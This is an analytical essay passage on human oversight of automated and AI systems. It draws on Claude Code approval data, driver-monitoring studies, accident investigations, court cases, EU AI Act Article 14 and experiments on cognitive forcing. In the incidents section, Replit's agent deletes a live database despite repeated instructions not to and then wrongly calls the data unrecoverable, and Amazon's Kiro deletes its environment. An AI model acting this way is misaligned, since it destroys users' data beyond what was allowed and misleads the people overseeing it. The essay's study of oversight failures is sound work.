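A misleading AI is harder to handle, because a person has to know enough to see that it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer can intervene only if she understands when to act and has the control to do it. She may not need every part of the skill of doing the task without AI. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering a function's exact syntax to matter less as AI writes more code, but they consider reading code, finding bugs and understanding concepts crucial for supervising the AI. In their study, the participants who used AI fell furthest behind the others at finding bugs.

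A skill can also matter because people need it to learn another. Adults can leave fractions to a calculator, but Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never masters them can't go on to algebra. Similarly, a junior reviewer who never judges simple claims may not be ready for the disputed ones that the company wants people to handle.

Whether a skill is worth keeping depends partly on how much time practice takes and how much it saves. Suppose regular practice without the software would take an accounting team 12 working days a year. Without practice, the team would lose 60 days to an outage, and one happens every ten years on average. The expected loss is then six days a year, so a firm that counts only outages would let the skill go. But if practice also helps the accountants catch errors that would otherwise take ten days a year to fix, it saves 16 days a year, which is more than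 the 12 it takes.

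## Usage records and surveys from products in use

Laboratory sessions are short, but companies that sell AI products have records of millions of ordinary sessions, and researchers have filmed drivers in everyday traffic for a month at a time. These records show how often people step in, but rarely how often they should have, because nobody has checked which outputs were wrong.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

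Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks permission before each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic concluded that people move from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when needed, and that the extra interruptions indicate "some form of active monitoring". The Decoder, however, wrote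 that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of closer attention. A user who has switched off the permission prompts can no longer reject an action, so interrupting is her only way to stop one. Suppose a turn would normally bring up five prompts and she rejects 3% of them. Together with a 5% interruption rate, she stops the agent about 20 times in 100 turns. If she then switches to automatic approval and interrupts 9% of turns, she stops it nine times. Her interruption rate has nearly doubled, but she intervenes less than half as often. (The five prompts are invented, and the sum assumes that Anthropic doesn't count a rejection as an interruption.)

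Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In 32% of all interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step herself. If those shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt only about 3% of turns to supply missing context or a correction. The interruption rate also leaves out users who let the agent finish and then read its code carefully.

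It is also unclear how much individual users changed. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more intervention regardless of how closely they watched.

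People can intervene less often because an agent has improved and needs less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes improvement a more plausible explanation than neglect. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so a session could have counted as a success even if both the agent and the user had missed a mistake.

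Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. This spares the user some of the monitoring if the agent asks at the right moments, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not. An agent that has misread the task without any sign of doubt won't ask, and a user who is used to its questions may take its silence as a sign that the work is going well.

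With agents that other developers built on Anthropic's models, people were less involved in harder tasks. A person had some part in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

### What a high approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It suggests that many of them click through by reflex, but users who read every prompt could also approve 97% of them.

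The agent may propose few bad commands. A 97% approval rate is ideal if the other 3% of prompts are exactly the ones that deserve rejection. If 10% deserve rejection, a user who rejects 3% can catch at most three in ten of them. In general, the share of bad prompts a user catches can't exceed the share of all prompts they reject divided by the share they should reject. Anthropic did not publish how many of the prompts deserved rejection.

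Users may also check the work at another point. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do read some of what it shows them. A programmer who will test the finished code has little reason to study each command in between, unless a command does something she can't undo, such as deleting a production database.

Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment that comes closer to separating these explanations. The vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automatic check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Inattention is the most likely cause of the approvals. The agent being good can't explain them, since the command was bad, and neither can a plan to review the work later if the damage would be irreversible.

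The testers were not working on their own projects, though, and some may have approved a destructive command because they had nothing to lose. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like the decline found in vigilance experiments, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through them faster from the start. Besides the 89%, a buyer would want to know how often the check blocks harmless commands, because blocking many of them wastes time and teaches people to override it.

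Anthropic's 97% figure covers only the prompts that users had left switched on, so the share of all actions that went ahead unchallenged must be higher. Many users had already removed prompts they didn't want. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let shell commands run without asking, nearly all of them broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

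Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it can't show how often harm occurs overall.

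All these figures come from a company measuring its own product, and it published the August ones to justify making auto mode the default. In February it interpreted experienced users' behaviour as active monitoring, and in August it interpreted approvals as habit. In both articles it argues against asking people to approve every action. The argument may well be right, and the testers' result is hard to dismiss, but Claude did much of the classifying, and outsiders can't reanalyse the logs. An independent researcher with access to the logs could measure how long people look at a prompt before approving it, and how often they later undo something they approved. Both would be better measures of attention than the approval rate.

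### A month in a partly automated car

Researchers can film drivers to see where they look and what they do with their hands. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, did this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, lending volunteers camera-equipped cars for a month. The cars steered themselves within the lane and kept their distance from the traffic ahead.

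In the first of these studies, ten people drove a Volvo S90. After a month with its Pilot Assist system, they were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using it, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). IIHS corrected these figures after finding errors in how its staff had coded the video. It recoded all the Volvo footage and dropped a second car from the analysis.

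*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) covers 29 Volvo drivers in three groups. Each group drove with a different version of the software because Volvo updated it during the three years of data collection. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or handled electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than when they drove unaided, as IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which had updated attention reminders, did not, but its drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time from the beginning, which left little room for an increase. The researchers had also recruited heavier highway users for this group, so they couldn't tell whether the software made any difference.

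The Tesla study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), shows in more detail how people adapt. It followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation as they drove a Model 3 with Autopilot. The car measured the turning force on the steering wheel as a sign of attention. If it detected none for a while, it showed a silent message and a flashing light. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, and finally it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

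| Week | Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The video suggests that drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car issued a reminder, although the last two columns alone would make them appear to be growing more attentive. In the periods around the initial reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. The share of time spent looking away from the road (not counting the car's own display) rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on things unrelated to driving. Once a reminder ended, drivers took their hands off again about a second sooner. In 3% of cases, they satisfied the sensor with a knee or another part of the body.

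People can therefore nudge the wheel without paying attention, much as they can click on a permission prompt without reading it. The number of reminders doesn't measure the number of lapses either, because about half of the reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect.

One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in that column is weak evidence about drivers in general. Mueller and colleagues also coded behaviour only from ten seconds before each alert sequence to ten seconds after it. They can't say whether people were less attentive over whole trips, or whether many short lapses are more dangerous than a few long ones. If longer lapses are riskier, as they think, the reminders may have done some good even though drivers were gaming them.

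### The MIT finding that drivers stayed vigilant

Fridman and colleagues (2019) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in an earlier MIT study of Tesla drivers, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, found 8,729 "tricky situations" among them, and concluded that drivers maintained functional vigilance, which roughly means that they still noticed trouble in time to deal with it. According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of the situations and responded promptly in 4.5%, while the rest fell under "other". No case involved a slow response or a missed problem.

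The weakness is that the researchers looked only at moments when Autopilot disengaged. If another car cut in while the driver was reading a message and Autopilot braked by itself, there would be no disengagement and the lapse would not enter the sample. Zero misses in about 8,700 cases would normally suggest a true miss rate below one in 2,900, but here that limit applies only to situations that ended in a disengagement.

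The drivers covered about 112,000 miles on Autopilot, also too few to rule out a rare but fatal lapse. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argued that the study fell well short of showing that the safety concerns were unfounded and that it avoided the difficult human factors.

Later work from MIT has been less reassuring. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in non-critical conditions. Their glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than with it off. Electrek reported that the data came from the MIT programme Fridman had previously led.

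Both results can be true. A driver may look away for longer and still take over every time he sees a reason to, so he would appear vigilant in a study that counts takeovers. Longer glances matter when something happens during one of them, which was too rare for the 2019 study to measure. According to the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, Pnina Gershon, who worked on the Tesla reminder study, has since described "check behaviors", brief glances that may satisfy a monitoring system without restoring the driver's attention. The evidence since 2019 suggests that drivers disengage more as they get used to partial automation, but it doesn't establish how many crashes this causes, which would require accident records.

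### What people say about their own attention

Surveys reach far more people than cameras do. In an IIHS survey described by Fleet Management Weekly, the vast majority of drivers who had received attention reminders called them helpful and said they felt safer using the technology. These drivers may be safer, but a driver could also find a reminder helpful because he relies on it to know when to look up from his phone. Asking whether reminders are helpful would not distinguish these two cases.

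*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Participants also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information to verifying the AI's answers and fitting them into their work.

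Theories of over-trust predict this, but the survey can't show that confidence in the AI caused people to think less. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email will rightly be confident in it and think little, because the task is easy and a mistake would do almost no harm. Thinking less could also keep people confident, since those who check less find fewer faults, as Lee and See argued.

People are also poor judges of their own attention. In the coding-agent experiment described earlier, participants who described themselves as generally thorough did not check more than the others. A knowledge worker who has stopped noticing errors may honestly report that she reviews everything. Another may report less critical thinking only because the work felt easier, even though she caught as many errors as before.

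In Baldeo's 2026 study of 1,923 adults, 58% said that AI did most of the thinking. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be only about two percentage points, but it is unclear what people meant by the answer. Someone who had AI write a whole report and never read it could give that answer, but so could someone who decided what to argue, rewrote the AI's draft, and still felt that AI did most of the thinking because it wrote most of the words. Like Lee and colleagues' survey, the study relies on self-report and cannot establish causation, since people who prefer to think less may hand more to AI.

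## Accident investigations and incident reports

Serious accidents are so rare that they rarely appear in usage logs or a month of filming. Investigators start from the harm and work backwards through recordings, system data and interviews. Their best reports show what the system did, what the person was doing and how long they had to step in. The automation in the two oldest cases below followed fixed rules, but its operators had the same job as people who oversee AI.

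### The Royal Majesty, 1995

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million. The ship was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. According to NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began with an antenna cable. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

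About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable came loose and the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading but ignores drift caused by wind and current. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions. The receiver marked them as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. Over the next day and a half, the ship drifted off course by about half a mile an hour.

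The officers plotted their position by hand every hour, but they used the same faulty GPS data. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own estimate, but both now came from the same speed and heading, so they matched. This is close to the correlation neglect described earlier, in which a person counts one piece of evidence twice. A separate radio navigation system was working, but the officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed.

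They missed several more warnings on the last evening:

- At about 6:45 pm, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck 17 miles to the west. Glare from the sun kept him from seeing it directly.
- From about 8:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket. The second officer, who had taken over the watch, did nothing.
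- At about 9:45, the captain asked the second officer if he had seen the next buoy. He said yes, although he hadn't, because the GPS showed the ship on course.
- Soon after 10:10, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The second officer again did nothing, and the ship grounded at 10:25.

A depth alarm might have given up to 40 minutes' warning, but someone had left it on its harbour setting of zero. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act. The officers had enough time to find the error, since it went unnoticed for more than a day.

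### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched off. The pilots knew at once that something was wrong, but the plane hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. While the captain was on his rest break, one copilot took the controls and raised the nose, so the plane climbed and lost speed. After 46 seconds, a continuous stall warning began. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the copilot kept raising it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off, but he hadn't seen how the problem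 began and didn't recognize the stall either.

The airspeed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Both copilots realized they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for this. Cockpit alerts also made the stall harder to recognize. Another alert had sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed became very low, because the computers then treated the wing-angle readings as invalid. When the copilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to make things worse.

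The copilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. They therefore lacked these skills from the start, and closer attention before the failure would probably not have helped much. The BEA also faulted the industry's safety model for assuming that a surprised crew would first steady the plane and then work out which procedure to use.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

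On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour with an operator behind the wheel. The table combines the car's data with the video of the operator, both from the NTSB investigation.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
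| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for a second | Looks up about now |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

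Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking because of concerns about false alarms, and it would not brake hard if braking could only soften a crash and not prevent it. Uber also had Volvo's own emergency braking switch off whenever the test system was driving, which left the operator as the only safeguard. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations.

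The operator was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Looking away that time had no consequences, which may have made it seem safe to do again.

Uber had a camera on the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had also gone from two operators per car to one. The NTSB named the operator's distraction, which it called "a typical effect of automation complacency", as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. The video shows that she was disengaged, but not whether she over-trusted the car. She may have been bored and willing to take a risk.

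### Tesla's Autopilot and other makers' systems

The NTSB had found earlier that overreliance on automation helped cause two crashes of partly automated Teslas, in Williston, Florida (2016) and Culver City, California (2018). The NTSB can only make recommendations, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order recalls. In December 2023, during an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger reminders to Autopilot through a software update.

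NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside about half, mostly because the data were insufficient or Autopilot had played no part. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. It immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had also crashed. Owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it. Even when reminders stayed on, drivers in the month-long Tesla study learned to satisfy them without watching the road.

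More recent cases concern both the driver's attention and the system's errors. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced system, had run red lights and entered the wrong lane. Even an attentive driver may have only a second or two to stop a car that starts through a red light. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department found that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" misled customers. Lee and See's theory suggests that the name matters, since people with no experience of a system may base their trust on its description.

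Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera to check that drivers are looking at the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2024 after two fatal crashes in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, and expanded the investigation in January 2025. Crashes like these can happen even when a driver is facing forward, because she may see a stopped car too late or expect the system to brake.

### Invented court cases and deleted databases

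People who pass on wrong AI output usually have far more time to check than drivers do. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a dispute with an insurance company, a lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at a second law firm, who put its contents into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the 27 citations. About nine were wrong, including at least two to cases that did not exist.

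Michael Wilner, the retired judge who reviewed the brief, asked about two of the citations. The lawyers sent a corrected version that still contained other AI errors. In May 2025, Wilner ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 and wrote that the invented cases had almost persuaded him. The second firm did not provide another check on the citations, possibly because each firm assumed the other had checked them.

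Coding agents can also cause damage through actions that nobody approved. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told it repeatedly not to make changes, according to Fortune. The agent's output then wrongly described the data as unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored them. Replit's chief executive apologized and said the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones. Closer attention might not have saved the database, because the agent could delete it without his approval.

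In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service after it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error, saying that Kiro requests authorization by default but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The permissions may well explain how the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. Because Amazon sells Kiro, it also has an interest in attributing the incident to user error.

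### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest person can take the blame, even if she had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Air France 447 was one of Elish's main examples.

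The Tempe case fits this description. Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Insurance Journal, 2019). The operator was later charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years' probation. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green also objects to the NTSB's conclusion. He agrees with the investigators that routine test runs wear down a driver's vigilance, and thinks they were therefore wrong to name the operator as the probable cause. Like Dekker and Hollnagel, he considers "automation complacency" a folk concept that puts the fault inside the person's head.

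In May 2026, a Paris appeals court took nearly the opposite view of Air France 447. It convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because it found mistakes but no proof that they had caused the crash. The presiding appeals judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) cites the agency's earlier finding that Airbus had known about problems with this type of airspeed probe since at least 2002. Both companies said they would appeal.

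The counterargument to Elish is that operators have real duties and sometimes neglect them. Poor equipment design doesn't excuse the Royal Majesty's second officer for telling his captain that he had seen a buoy when he hadn't. The Tempe operator's job was to watch the road, and company policy banned phones. A jury can also divide the blame, as a federal jury in Miami did in August 2025. It found a Tesla driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in which the driver, who was using Autopilot, reached for his dropped phone and killed a young woman. Tesla's share of the damages, most of it punitive, came to about $243 million. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

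One way to separate a person's fault from a system's is to ask whether someone else with the same training would have done the same thing. On the Royal Majesty, three watch officers and the captain all missed the letters on the GPS screen, which suggests that the display and training were poor, but only the second officer lied about the buoy. The BEA found that other crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed, so replacing the two copilots might not have saved Air France 447. The question is harder for Tempe because Uber's supervisors rarely looked at what their operators did.

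Who is held responsible affects prevention. An insurance company that can blame its claims reviewer for every bad refusal has less reason to reduce her quota, but if she is never responsible, she has less reason to read the drafts. Each should answer for what they control. The company sets the quota and can test how often she catches errors, while she decides whether to report that she can't do the job properly at that pace.

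### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides these duties between the companies that develop high-risk AI systems and the organizations that use them. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
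- remain aware of automation bias, which the law describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore or override the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

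These duties would have applied from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The new dates, reported in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, ships or aircraft, which have their own EU safety rules. It might not cover the claims reviewer either, because the Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims handling in general.

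Article 14 is weakest on automation bias. A developer could try to satisfy that part with a training slide that says "Do not over-rely on the system", but a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still miss errors. The article doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. Its requirements for a working override and a safe way to stop are more concrete, but an override would have done little on the Royal Majesty, where the officers could have taken manual control at any time and saw no reason to.

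### Successful interventions and hindsight

Accident reports are written after failures, so they can't show how often people step in successfully. Suppose the operators of a fleet of test cars face 200 emergencies and handle 198 of them. The other two end in crashes, and both investigations find that the operator was looking at a phone. Human oversight worked 99% of the time, but someone who read only the two reports might conclude that it doesn't work.

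The figures needed to correct this impression sometimes exist. By the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, according to the NTSB. When an operator took over, a tablet also prompted her to mark whether the situation had been critical. Counting these critical takeovers and checking them against the video would give a rough idea of how often operators prevented a crash. Without the number of miles driven and comparable figures for unaided driving, the 211 Tesla crashes also can't show whether Autopilot made crashes more or less likely.

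Hindsight also makes errors look more obvious than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Anyone who reads about the Royal Majesty knows that the red lights were on Nantucket, but the second officer had a map display that put the ship within 200 metres of its planned course and a GPS that had been reliable for more than three years. He still should have investigated the lights, though they were less alarming to him than to a reader who knows about the shoal.

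Testimony after an accident is not very reliable. The Royal Majesty's chief officer said he had compared the GPS with the radio navigation system at 5 and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. At the rate the ship was drifting, the gap should have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two. The Tempe operator told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no such activity. If an AI product doesn't record what a reviewer opened and for how long, investigators may have little besides the reviewer's own account.

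## Tests of designs that make people judge for themselves

Experimenters can test whether a design change helps, whereas accident investigators can't rerun an accident to see whether the better display or stricter procedure they recommend would have prevented it or reduced the harm. In a typical comparison, one group of people gets a different design, and the experimenters count how many errors each group catches. Many of these experiments concern the moment when a person decides whether to accept the system's answer.

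### Answering first, waiting or asking for advice

The idea of cognitive forcing, or making people reason before they accept an answer, comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on her first one. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three ways of doing this with AI:

- Participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.
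- They waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer.
- They saw the AI's answer only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and, for each one, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient three times out of four. For comparison, some participants saw the AI's answer and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

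| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI's answer shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people judge for themselves more than tripled their success on the questions the AI got wrong, and the three versions did not differ significantly. But people with no AI did much better, getting about half of those questions right. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer had presumably done about as well at first, so some of them must have switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

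Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. On the rest, the table implies that people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the answer immediately and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore lost about five points where the AI was right and gained 19 where it was wrong. At those rates, it would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time, and would lower accuracy by about four points if the AI was right 95% of the time. These estimates are rough, because the five-point loss could partly be chance, but they suggest that forcing suits AIs that are often wrong, or decisions in which accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

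Buçinca and her co-authors concluded that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. That is true of the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. On questions the AI got wrong, success rose from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on the trait, and from 3% to 6% among the rest, which could be chance. But the two groups improved almost equally at picking the right ingredient to replace, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among the rest. People who don't enjoy effortful thinking therefore seem to have noticed the AI's mistakes almost as often, but had more trouble with the rest of the task.

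Participants rated the forcing designs slightly lower than immediate answers. Asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, they gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the immediate answers 3.78, a difference that could be chance. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, overstates this result when it says participants disliked the forcing designs. Only people high in need for cognition rated forcing significantly lower (3.44 compared with 3.75), although they had gained the most from it. The study took 15 minutes, so it can't show how people would feel after a year. The article also quotes a warning that people typically abandon consumer products that demand mental effort, however much their decisions would benefit.

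An employer also has to pay for the time. If the claims reviewer had to wait 30 seconds for each of her 400 drafts, she would spend three hours and 20 minutes of an eight-hour day waiting.

### Later tests of cognitive forcing

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied cognitive forcing to longer work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed five pieces of AI writing, each with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the plans had a planted flaw, such as a missing step. One group took a short quiz on what the plan assumed. A second picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third did both, and a control group did neither.

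None of the three designs did significantly better than the control group. The quiz group accepted flawed work significantly less often than only the group given the what-if questions, although the abstract describes the quiz as having "most effectively reduced overreliance". The researchers assigned people to the groups in turn, yet 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the quiz group. If the least patient people dropped out of the quiz group, those who stayed would have looked more careful even if the quiz did nothing.

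The paper's regression analysis is hard to interpret because it contradicts the simple averages twice. The averages show that the quiz group judged the work more accurately than the control group, and that sound plans were easier to judge than flawed ones. The regression shows the reverse of both, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If they did, the regression shows that the quiz group was significantly more accurate than the control group, though the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons.

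People who had both the quiz and the what-if questions rated their design the most helpful, but they weren't significantly more accurate than the control group. A company that chose a design by asking users which one helped them think could easily pick one that doesn't work.

The form of the advice can matter too. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. A biased AI recommended the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Both clinicians and non-experts followed its recommendations, although people without its advice showed no such bias. When the AI only flagged a feature of the case without recommending an action, participants' decisions stayed unbiased.

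Some experiments may unintentionally make people judge for themselves. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for urgent medical decisions and found no significant difference between a display that only summarized the patient's information and one that also recommended a treatment. The recommendation came at the end of each case, and by then participants had often made an initial decision, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the recommendation appeared at the start.

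A 2022 blog post, *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, advised caution about claims that a "small nudge" has a "big effect", and the later results support that advice. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse. This may be because people who complete a required step feel that they have checked.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

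In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people spot an AI's mistakes, as many designers had expected. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI than alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. A fluent explanation can make an answer seem better supported without giving the reader any way to test it.

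In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. The difficulty of the maze and of the explanation, and the money at stake, all affected how often people accepted wrong answers. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided.

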